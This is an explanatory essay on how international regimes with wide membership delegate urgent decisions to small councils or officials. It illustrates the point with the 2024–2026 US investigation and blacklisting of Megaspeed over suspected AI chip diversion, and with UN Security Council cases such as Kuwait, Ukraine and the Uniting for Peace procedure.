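# Delegating urgent decisions to small executive organs in international regimes with wide membership

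## Why large memberships hand urgent decisions to a few

International organisations with wide membership often let a small council or a single official make urgent decisions for all their members. The member states agree to this in the founding treaty and usually keep some way to question the decisions afterwards. The arrangement is used in fields as different as weapons inspection and emergency lending, and some draft treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) include it.

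Large memberships delegate urgent decisions mainly because a full assembly acts too slowly. A body of 150 or more states typically meets in full once a year, and many delegates cannot accept a text until their governments have approved it. A budget can wait that long, but some decisions cannot. A government can clear evidence out of a building in days, and a lorryload of restricted computer chips can cross a border overnight, so the evidence or the chips may be gone before the assembly votes.

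In Article 24(1) of the United Nations Charter, the members give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security in order to "ensure prompt and effective action". They also agree that the Council acts on their behalf.

### The three layers

Most large organisations have three layers. Every member state sits in the plenary organ, such as the UN General Assembly, which normally adopts the budget, elects members of the smaller bodies and sets general policy. The executive organ is a smaller council or board that decides between meetings of the plenary. It can meet at short notice, and it handles cases where a particular state's conduct or request needs an answer. The executive head, with a title such as Director General or Managing Director, runs the secretariat, gathers the facts, puts proposals to the council and carries out its decisions. In some organisations, the executive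 head may also take a first step alone.

Some treaties let the plenary overrule the council, while others let it only debate and recommend. The strength of oversight therefore varies widely. Oversight here means the wider membership's power to be told of a decision, question it, and end or reverse it.

### Supplier states and importing states

No such organisation exists for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Governments control the trade through national export rules, most importantly those of the United States. A supplier state can withhold chips, or the machines that make them, because its firms design or make them. An importing state gets its chips from supplier states.

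The rules target diversion, which is the movement of controlled goods to an unauthorised user, place or purpose. Including "purpose" matters because a chip can be put to unauthorised use without leaving its rack. For example, a data centre in one country can rent computing power over the internet to a company in another.

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released a rule against both kinds of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS can add more countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They also need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world for data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and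 certain other countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that exports to about 40 countries needed licences before BIS added the five.

The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after its release, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may amend the rule in response, but the importing states have no vote on it. They also have no say when the US government relaxes its controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

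Importing states have practical reasons to mind. In the four Southeast Asian countries, US-headquartered companies are exempt from the new requirement if they report their shipments, but local firms are not. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes an adviser to AI companies who expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. He says those affected include telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. He adds that lenders wait when a borrower cannot say when the chips will arrive.

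There is also a political objection. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale describe Southeast Asia's message to Washington and Beijing over more than a decade as "Don't make us choose sides", meaning that governments there want to make their own decisions on trade and investment.

The official replies were milder than that commentary. Singapore defended its reputation and said it was discussing the details with the US authorities (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. It also reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate US checks on its soil.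 He added, according to the summary, that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country and that his government tracks those that do. If that is right, importing states hold information that a supplier state needs, which gives them a reason to be included in the decision besides bearing its costs.

### Four choices in any delegation

If supplier and importing states set up a council that could suspend chip shipments to a suspected diverter, its founders would have to settle four things.

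They would first decide who may start the process. If only supplier states can bring a case, importing states cannot put a supplier's conduct on the agenda. If the executive head can bring one, the secretariat's view of the evidence carries great weight.

The next choice is whether the head alone, a council, or some of the council's members will decide. A council of ten decides faster than an assembly of 150, but it excludes 140 states from the decision, and much of the argument over any such body is about which states get seats.

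The members then vote. Under an approval rule, the action cannot go ahead until a stated number of members vote for it, whereas under a blocking rule it goes ahead unless a stated number vote against it by a deadline.

Last, the founders need a way for the wider membership to undo the result. A common device is the provisional measure, an urgent step that ends on a set date unless a larger body confirms it. If the plenary cannot assemble a majority for anything, a suspension of shipments that needs its confirmation within 30 days will lapse, while one that stays in force until repealed will continue indefinitely, even though every member can review both. The date must also leave the plenary enough time to meet and consider the measure. Some effects cannot be reversed, such as the three months a data centre operator loses when its chips arrive late.

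### What three abstentions do

Abstentions widen the difference between the two voting rules, which is easy to miss when everyone votes. In a council of ten, an action needs six votes in favor to proceed under the approval rule, but six votes against to be stopped under the blocking rule. If three members abstain, seven votes remain.

| For | Against | Abstain | Approval rule | Blocking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
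| 6 | 1 | 3 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Fails | Goes ahead |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Fails | Goes ahead |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Fails | Stopped |

An abstention works like a vote against under the approval rule and like a vote in favour under the blocking rule. The outcome can therefore go against a clear majority of those voting. The action fails under the approval rule with five in favour and two against, and goes ahead under the blocking rule with two in favour and five against.

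The gap grows with the number of abstentions. Suppose a council has *N* members, *a* of them abstain, and either rule requires *k* votes. If *Y* members vote in favour, the action passes under the approval rule when *Y* is at least *k*, and is blocked under the blocking rule when *N* − *a* − *Y* is at least *k*. The two rules give opposite results for the 2*k* − *N* + *a* − 1 values of *Y* between these thresholds. In the council of ten, where *k* is six, there is one such split when everybody votes (the five-five tie) and four when three abstain. Once five members abstain, neither side can reach six, so the approval rule always produces inaction and the blocking rule always produces action.

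Governments may abstain because they do not want to offend either side or because their instructions have not arrived. A short deadline makes late instructions more likely, especially for small foreign ministries. Abstentions therefore favour an action's proposers under a blocking rule and its opponents under an approval rule.

A council cannot easily change its voting rule in the middle of a crisis. The International Court of Justice held in 1955 that an organ's method of voting is part of its constitution, and that the UN General Assembly could not adopt the League of Nations Council's unanimity rule without a constitutional amendment. Sarooshi (2003), in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers*, agrees that the members must consent but argues that they can also do so informally, by not objecting to a new practice. His main example is the veto. Article 27(3) of the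 UN Charter requires the concurring votes of the Security Council's permanent members, yet the Court found in its 1971 Namibia opinion that a permanent member's voluntary abstention does not bar a resolution, because the Council had long worked that way and the UN's members generally accepted it.

In Sarooshi's account, a state's silence counts as consent only if the state knew of the change and had a forum in which to protest. He presumes that every member knew of a decision taken by the plenary. When a smaller organ decides, much depends on whether the secretariat notified the states that do not sit on it, some of which lack the staff to follow every organisation they belong to. Sarooshi is writing about changes to treaties, but a blocking rule also treats silence as permission, and the same two conditions are a reasonable test of whether it does so fairly.

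### Lending a power and giving it away

States that hand a power to an international body may be lending it or giving it away, and lawyers have often used the same words for both. Sarooshi describes a spectrum that runs from the organisation acting merely as the states' agent, through delegation and then transfer, to the states ceding the power altogether. He classifies each arrangement by whether the state can revoke the power, how much control it keeps over how the power is used, and whether it may still use the power itself alongside the organisation. The classification does not depend on the type of power, so a state can lend the power to make law and give away a minor administrative task.

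A state that supplies chips might let an international council suspend its export licences. The state has lent this power if it can withdraw its consent, direct the council's decisions and still suspend licences itself, and has given it away if it has surrendered all three abilities. Most realistic schemes would fall somewhere between, and Sarooshi concedes that the boundaries are not precise. Where a scheme falls helps to determine whether the organisation acts for the state or in its own right, whose interpretation of the power prevails when both use it, and who is responsible for a breach of international law.

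Jost Delbrück, a German scholar of the Charter, objected that the Security Council's enforcement powers come from the Charter itself, so the member states never delegated them. Sarooshi finds this too formal because he sees the states acting together as the source of the powers and the treaty as their instrument. The wording of Article 24(1), in which the members "confer" responsibility on the Council, supports Sarooshi's view.

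### Passing a power further down

A council that has been given a power may want to delegate it, usually to the executive head, who can act before the council has assembled. Sarooshi (2004), in *The Essentially Contested Nature of the Concept of Sovereignty*, argues that international organisations may generally do this, but within limits. He draws the limits from the old legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, under which a person who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again. The reasoning is that states chose a particular organ for its membership and its way of deciding, and they lose both safeguards if someone else exercises the power.

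The leading case is *Meroni v High Authority*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1958. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community (a forerunner of the European Union), had delegated some decisions to two subsidiary bodies. The Court distinguished clearly defined executive tasks, which a supervisor can check against objective criteria, from wide discretion, which transfers the real choice to the delegate. The subsidiary bodies had wide discretion, and the Court held that the High Authority's right to refuse approval was not a sufficient safeguard. It also objected that the bodies were exempt from duties that bound the High Authority, such as giving reasons and submitting to review by the Court.

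Sarooshi derives three limits on delegation. An organ may not delegate a power that the treaty reserves to it, expressly or by implication. It may delegate a broad discretion only if it can change the resulting decisions at any time. Any restrictions on its own use of a power must also bind whoever receives that power. On this reading, a chip council that let its executive head freeze shipments at discretion would need the power to narrow or shorten a freeze as well as to refuse it.

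How far these limits bind organisations outside Europe is less certain. *Meroni* was a ruling about one European treaty, and Sarooshi infers from the tenor of the judgment that a right to change decisions would have made the scheme lawful. He extends the rule to other organisations on the ground that many national legal systems contain it, but it may not be strict in those systems. In the United States, one of his main examples, the Supreme Court observed in 1996 that it had upheld every delegation brought before it since striking down two in 1935, even those with sweeping standards.

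In Sarooshi's view, the right to hold the organisation to account belongs to all its members collectively, including those that joined late, and no state can claim it alone. He suggests the plenary as a convenient place to exercise this right, where the treaty allows. The plenary's formal powers therefore matter much more to an importing state outside the council than a general promise of consultation.

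### Paralysis and lasting loss of control

A small membership does not by itself prevent the paralysis feared by those who want a small organ to have emergency powers. After the Second World War, the peace treaty with Italy left the future of Italy's African colonies to Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, which could not agree. The treaty's drafters had foreseen this and provided that the decision would pass to the UN General Assembly after one year. From 1949 the Assembly adopted a series of resolutions on Libya, Eritrea and Somalia. The larger body broke the smaller one's deadlock because the treaty set a deadline and named who would decide next.

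Members outside the small organ fear they will not get the power back. Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, argue that emergency arrangements tend to become normal and that many of today's international institutions began as emergency measures. Provisional measures are meant to address this fear, but they do so only if someone other than the organ that imposed them decides whether to renew them.

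For importing states, the two fears are connected. A procedure so slow that a chip council could never act would protect them from the council, but it would not secure their supply of chips, because the supplier state would still control exports and could act alone, as the United States did in November 2026.

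## The United States and suspected chip diversion at Megaspeed, 2024–2026

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, on a trade blacklist because of the risk that it would divert AI chips from the US designer Nvidia to China. Officials had opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025, 17 months before the listing. They did not need any other country's consent, so the delay arose within the US government.

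### The scale of smuggling

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 such chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That many chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. She does not say who made the estimate or give a range.

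Her article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, who explains why any such figure is uncertain. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and their combined volume is a minimum for the total. The research institute Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have built statistical models of the total from those reports. But nobody knows what share of the smuggling stays hidden. If half of it does, the true total is twice the detected volume, and if 90% does, it is ten times. Two researchers using the same cases could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of five.

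The way AI chips are made and sold helps smugglers. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made in other countries, where US law enforcement cannot easily reach. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections overseas. Feldgoise does not expect this to stop all smuggling and thinks the realistic aim is to break up the large rings. CSET's researchers think remote checks on chips' locations would help.

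### Powers to stop a named company

BIS can stop sales quickly by sending a single exporter a letter that requires a licence for certain sales from then on. It did this to Nvidia in 2022, when the government ordered the company to halt sales to China, as Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales* recounts. Nvidia said in a filing that the new requirement would address the risk of military use in China or diversion to military users there. BIS does not have to publish such letters, so an importing state may not learn of one until the chips fail to arrive.

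A temporary denial order is harsher, because it bars the named company from taking part in any US exports. Under section 766.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, a senior Commerce official can issue one to prevent an imminent violation, without first hearing from the company. The order lasts up to 180 days, and the same official can renew it. Although the order is formally provisional, nobody outside the Commerce Department has to confirm it.

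Megaspeed ended up on the Entity List, a US blacklist. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods covered by US export controls needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restated the legal test for listing when it added companies in October 2025. The government can list an organisation without proving that anyone broke the law, as long as it has reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

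The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Department of Commerce chairs the committee, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The committee adds an organisation by majority vote but removes one, or changes its entry, only by unanimous vote. Because a listing has no end date, a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

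Once the committee has agreed, its decision can take effect immediately. The Megaspeed listing applied as soon as the government opened the text to public inspection, before formal publication on 25 November, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

### Two investigations of one company

Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed, and the table compares the two inquiries. The US dates come mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments on 17 November 2026, as summarised by the news site MeriTalk. The Singaporean dates come from the country's Ministry of Home Affairs, as reported in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports the pause in late 2025.

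| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs start their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records | |
| June 2025 | BIS inspects Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities; Nvidia puts the company on its "no-sell" list | Officials first learn of US interest in Megaspeed, at the inspection on 24 June |
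| Late 2025 | Justice asks Commerce to pause, and takes the lead | |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS announces new licence rules | |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce lists Megaspeed and six other companies | The inquiry into Megaspeed continues |

For about four months, then, two friendly governments were investigating the same company, and one of them did not know that the other was.

Nvidia decided to stop selling within about a month of the request for records, faster than any government measure, but the decision may not have stopped deliveries. Business Today, relaying a press investigation, reports that Malaysian trade records from November 2025 show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million. These could have come from earlier orders or from server makers that resell Nvidia's chips.

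Nvidia had also told the US government that its inspections found Megaspeed's hardware where it should be. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records then suggested that Nvidia had missed 50,000 chips sold through its hardware partners. Nvidia replied that it had since inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but declined to give a number.

Reports also differ on how much Megaspeed bought. The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* puts the total at more than $4.8 billion of advanced chips since June 2024, while CBS News, citing records, reports up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers. Servers include parts other than chips, which may explain some of the gap.

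### Shipping chips and renting them out

Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was unlawful throughout these years. Renting computing power to a Chinese company on chips that stayed in Malaysia or Singapore was generally lawful until the new rule. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* names the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as customers that data centres could legally serve. Megaspeed's data centres reportedly served Alibaba, but according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, the authorities suspected that some chips had gone to China.

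BIS now maintains that the older rule was stricter than many companies had assumed. That rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes BIS as explaining that the phrase always covered exports in which the Chinese company was the direct or indirect buyer, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS told companies that had broken the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. An exporter that supplied a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer could therefore have needed a licence before November 2026, even if no chip left the building. This is the agency's own interpretation, which it published after exports of this kind had already taken place.

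The November rule is less open to dispute. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre serving companies from Macau or from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites.

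BIS also made exporters responsible for finding out who owns and controls a foreign data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough of this information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the parties report it. Data centres that already provide large volumes of computing to the affected companies have 90 days to get licences.

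### What the listing changed

Commerce listed the seven companies on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" that they could be involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or purposes, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. It did not find that diversion had occurred. Three of the companies are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand, and a Commerce official told Reuters that the other six had some link to Megaspeed. BIS will presume that it should deny any application for a licence to supply them.

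Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and that inspections by the US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations. It also said that Singapore's investigation had ended without action against it, but on 12 November the Ministry of Home Affairs said its inquiry into the company was still open. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions is one of the seven, called that designation erroneous. It said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every available legal avenue to challenge the decision. The Financial Times reported that Apex had financed Megaspeed through a Malaysian subsidiary.

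Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the US National Security Council under President Biden, criticised the listing as too weak. US export controls can cover goods made abroad with US technology, but an Entity List entry covers them only if it carries a label called Footnote 4. Commerce had used the label for Chinese companies listed over their access to AI chips but left it off all seven of these entries. Since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors, McGuire concluded that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them.

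Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes this, though the analysis is its reporter's own, not Commerce's. A separate US rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and BIS kept it in November. The listing also goes further than the new country rules, which only require a licence, because a listed company's application starts with a presumption of denial. This reply looks right about the most advanced chips. McGuire's point still holds for less powerful foreign-made processors and for networking equipment, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy. It is unclear whether Commerce meant to leave that gap.

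The licence requirement also does little about hardware that Megaspeed already has, beyond making it harder to repair and replace.

### Why 17 months passed

Lack of evidence does not seem to be the main reason. The legal test is modest, and according to the report relayed by Business Today, BIS had enough evidence to proceed when it paused. Outsiders cannot check this, and officials would have had some reason to hesitate if Megaspeed's account of its clean inspections is accurate.

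The criminal case explains part of the delay. Commerce made no further progress after Justice asked it to suspend its investigation and hand it over. Prosecutors can have good reasons to ask for this, such as to avoid alerting suspects. But the criminal inquiry cannot have ruled out a listing, because Commerce listed the company in November 2026 while Justice was still investigating. The government also reportedly imposed no interim export ban when the case changed hands. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports of this in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Yeni Şafak described in *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*.

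In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel asked the investigators for a meeting and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, had allowed him to contact them. The investigators refused, and some worried that the contact could compromise the case. Kessler told them to continue the investigation and follow the rules. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, which relays New York Times reporting, says officials thought the way the case was transferred may have delayed efforts to stop shipments. The Times did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the suspension.

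Policy towards China probably mattered more. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, and that Commerce was avoiding new listings of Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. Megaspeed's customers were Chinese, though the company itself is not, and one of the seven listed companies belongs to Alibaba.

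At about the same time, BIS suspended another measure, a September 2025 rule that extended its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was to last a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but Cantwell's letter gives its end date as 10 January 2027. During the suspension, listing a parent company does not automatically cover its subsidiaries, so officials have to find and name each one.

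The cabinet was also openly split. According to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months and that Commerce had not. This is puzzling because Commerce alone could not have defeated the proposal under the committee's voting rule, assuming each department has one vote and a majority means more than half of the members. If the Treasury took part, it could have joined State and Defense to list the company by three votes out of five. Without the Treasury, those two would have needed the vote of Energy, whose position Bessent did not mention.

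IBTimes UK reports that other agencies proposed the listing and Commerce did not act on it, possibly because the proposal never came to a vote. Commerce chairs the committee and runs the list, so it may have been able to hold a case back without winning a vote. If so, Commerce's control of the agenda mattered more than the majority rule.

Some former officials allege obstruction. According to a source quoted by CBS News, as relayed in NDTV Profit's *Washington Went Easy On Nvidia?*, Commerce sharply scaled back 50 to 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips after its officials met the company's executives. Frustrated investigators reportedly began taking cases to the FBI instead. Lutnick's spokesperson called the claim that he interfered "completely false". The allegation remains unproven, since the sources are anonymous and a department can drop weak cases for legitimate reasons.

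The timing of the eventual decision still suggests that politics influenced it. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) places the listing about two weeks after press coverage made the company notorious, and after Bessent had publicly complained that Commerce had not acted. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council also wrote and directed the new rule of 16 November, although the rule is BIS's own. Officials may have had unpublished new evidence, but the visible change in those two weeks was in the political pressure on Commerce.

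### What the importing states did

Singapore's inquiry, prompted by an anonymous tip, began before most of the known US steps. Police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. The suspected offence was lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the servers, which is a crime in Singapore whether or not US controls cover the chips.

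The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and Singapore could not tell whether they stayed there. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that the law and home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said on 3 March 2025, "We have no visibility beyond our borders", and that he asked both the United States and Malaysia for information. Singapore particularly wanted records from Supermicro, a US company that had supplied servers and was giving the Singapore police only "limited cooperation". Singaporean officials raised this with the US authorities at a meeting on 7 July and have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025.

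In November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs complained publicly that it had received little help. Prime Minister Wong was milder on 24 November, saying "We did ask for some information – not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that when the newspaper asked the US agencies to respond, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department pointed to the charges it brought in March 2026 against a Supermicro co-founder and two others. The co-founder denies the charges. A criminal investigation of people linked to the supplier may have given US prosecutors a reason to withhold the supplier's records, but they have not said so.

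Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that he had received no evidence of data centre tenants re-exporting chips in breach of US rules and that he would want to see the shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse", he said, according to Head Topics. His ministry was meanwhile investigating Megaspeed's local unit and checking with customs whether chips had left the country.

A day after the US listing, the ministry said it would advise all data centre operators in Malaysia not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies. Malaysia had no part in choosing the companies, but its advice may affect Megaspeed more than the listing does. A US licence requirement mainly restricts new supplies, whereas an operator that withdraws space and services can take existing chips out of use.

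Indonesian authorities had already raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026, during an inquiry requested by the FBI. Ang reports that they found server racks without the expected processors, which suggests that the chips were never installed there. When the November rule came out, Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her government was prepared for the rule, did not want Thailand to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely.

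How much these governments can do alone depends on their laws. Maria Monica Wihardja of Singapore's ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute told CNA that Singapore and Malaysia have export control systems, Thailand has not fully implemented its framework, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws. She said a buyer in Indonesia may be able to re-export an imported chip without clear legal consequences.

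The United States has offered importing states different terms. It imposed a separate licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. It has also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict trade with them more broadly. Singapore is now negotiating more information sharing and what Wong called "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He did not mention a role for Singapore in deciding which companies the United States lists.

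## The UN Security Council and the General Assembly

The US officials who blacklisted Megaspeed acted without any other country's consent. The UN Security Council has consent in advance, because every UN member promised on joining to carry out its decisions. Its fifteen members therefore decide for all 193, and they can cut off trade with a whole state or freeze one person's assets worldwide. They have sometimes acted within hours, but at other times a single veto has blocked a decision.

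### The Charter's division of labour

Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly is the plenary organ and the Security Council is the executive organ for peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently. The Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

The "prompt and effective action" called for in Article 24 of the UN Charter depends on two duties. Article 28 requires each Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times so that the Council can meet whenever it needs to, whereas the Assembly's regular sessions are annual. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. This saves time after a vote because a binding resolution needs no ratification, although many governments must still pass domestic rules to apply it.

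Article 12 keeps the two bodies from giving conflicting advice. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may discuss it but may not make recommendations on it unless the Council asks. Members have loosened this rule in practice. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice noted that the two bodies increasingly dealt with the same matter in parallel and accepted the practice as consistent with Article 12.

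Under Article 27 of the Charter, Council decisions need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto a non-procedural decision by voting against it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it need not abstain from votes on sanctions or the use of force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

The Assembly has little formal oversight of the Council. It receives an annual report from the Council, which it may debate and make recommendations on, but the Charter does not let it amend or repeal Council decisions, and these remain in force without its confirmation. A state without a Council seat can join a discussion, without a vote, if the Council thinks the matter specially affects that state's interests. The Council must invite such a state, on the same terms, if it is a party to the dispute under discussion.

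### Kuwait in 1990 and Ukraine in 2022

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Council met the same day and adopted resolution 660, which condemned the invasion and demanded an immediate withdrawal, by 14 votes to none. Yemen did not take part. Four days later, on 6 August, the Council adopted resolution 661, which required every UN member to impose a near-total trade embargo on Iraq. The vote was 13 to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining.

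Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, the Council voted on a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded that Russia withdraw. Eleven members voted in favour, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia held the Council's rotating presidency that month, so its ambassador also chaired the meeting.

The Council met and voted quickly in both cases. In 1990 no permanent member wanted to protect Iraq, whereas in 2022 the invader was itself a permanent member. Because the Council is a standing body, it can always meet in time, but it can act only if the five permanent members agree or at least abstain.

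The embargo on Iraq had a different fault. Resolution 661 had no end date, so the Council could lift the embargo only by passing a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Lawyers call this a reverse veto. In the late 1990s France, Russia and China pressed to ease or end the embargo, but the United States and the United Kingdom would not agree to lift it. The Council had imposed the embargo within four days of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but did not lift it until May 2003, nearly 13 years later.

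### Uniting for Peace

In June 1950 the Council could recommend military help for South Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further action. The United States and its allies then proposed a way to take a blocked case to the Assembly, which adopted the plan as *Uniting for peace* on 3 November 1950.

1. The permanent members disagree, and the Council therefore fails to act on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression.
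2. If the Assembly is not in session, the Council can request an emergency special session by a vote of any seven members (nine since the Council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965). A majority of all UN members can also request one. Any single state can start this second route by asking the Secretary-General, the UN's executive head, who then contacts the other members by the quickest means available.
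3. The session opens within 24 hours of the request, and the Secretary-General gives the members at least 12 hours' notice.
4. The Assembly takes up the matter in full session straight away, without first sending it to a committee.
5. It may recommend collective measures to the members, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

The United Nations University notes that the veto does not apply to the Council's request. Asking another body to meet is a procedural step, so any nine votes are enough. The sponsors took care to keep the request within the Charter, which allows the Council to ask for a special session under Article 20. According to the United Nations record of the drafting debate, some delegates doubted that a request from individual Council members would qualify without a Council vote. The sponsors disagreed but accepted a formal vote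 to settle the doubt.

The Security Council called the General Assembly's first emergency session in 1956 despite opposition from two permanent members. Israel, France and the United Kingdom had attacked Egypt that autumn, and Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* records that France and the United Kingdom vetoed the Council's attempts to respond. They also voted against sending the matter to the Assembly, but the motion passed with the votes of seven of the eleven members, exactly the number required.

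That session led to the first UN peacekeeping force and helped to end the invasion, according to The New Arab's *Can UN Resolution 377 help overturn US's Gaza war veto*. The Assembly's own contribution is hard to judge because Egypt consented to the force and the United States was putting heavy financial pressure on Britain to withdraw.

By the United Nations University's count, UN members have used the Uniting for Peace procedure for eleven emergency sessions and one regular session. The Security Council requested eight of these sessions, and the wider membership requested four.

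One of the eight concerned Ukraine. On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia's veto, the Council voted to call an emergency session. The vote was again eleven to one with three abstentions, but this time Russia's vote against could not block the decision. The session opened the next day. On 2 March the Assembly demanded, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions, that Russia withdraw its forces immediately, completely and unconditionally. On 24 March it adopted a second resolution, on the war's humanitarian consequences, by 140 votes to 5 with 38 abstentions.

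Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority for such recommendations, counting only the members that vote for or against. On 2 March, 146 states did so, so 98 votes in favour would have been enough. An abstention in the Assembly therefore favours neither side, whereas in the Council it makes the required nine votes harder to reach.

The Assembly made its demand six days after the invasion began, but Russia did not comply. The Council had been only two days faster in imposing an embargo on Iraq.

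### A debate after every veto

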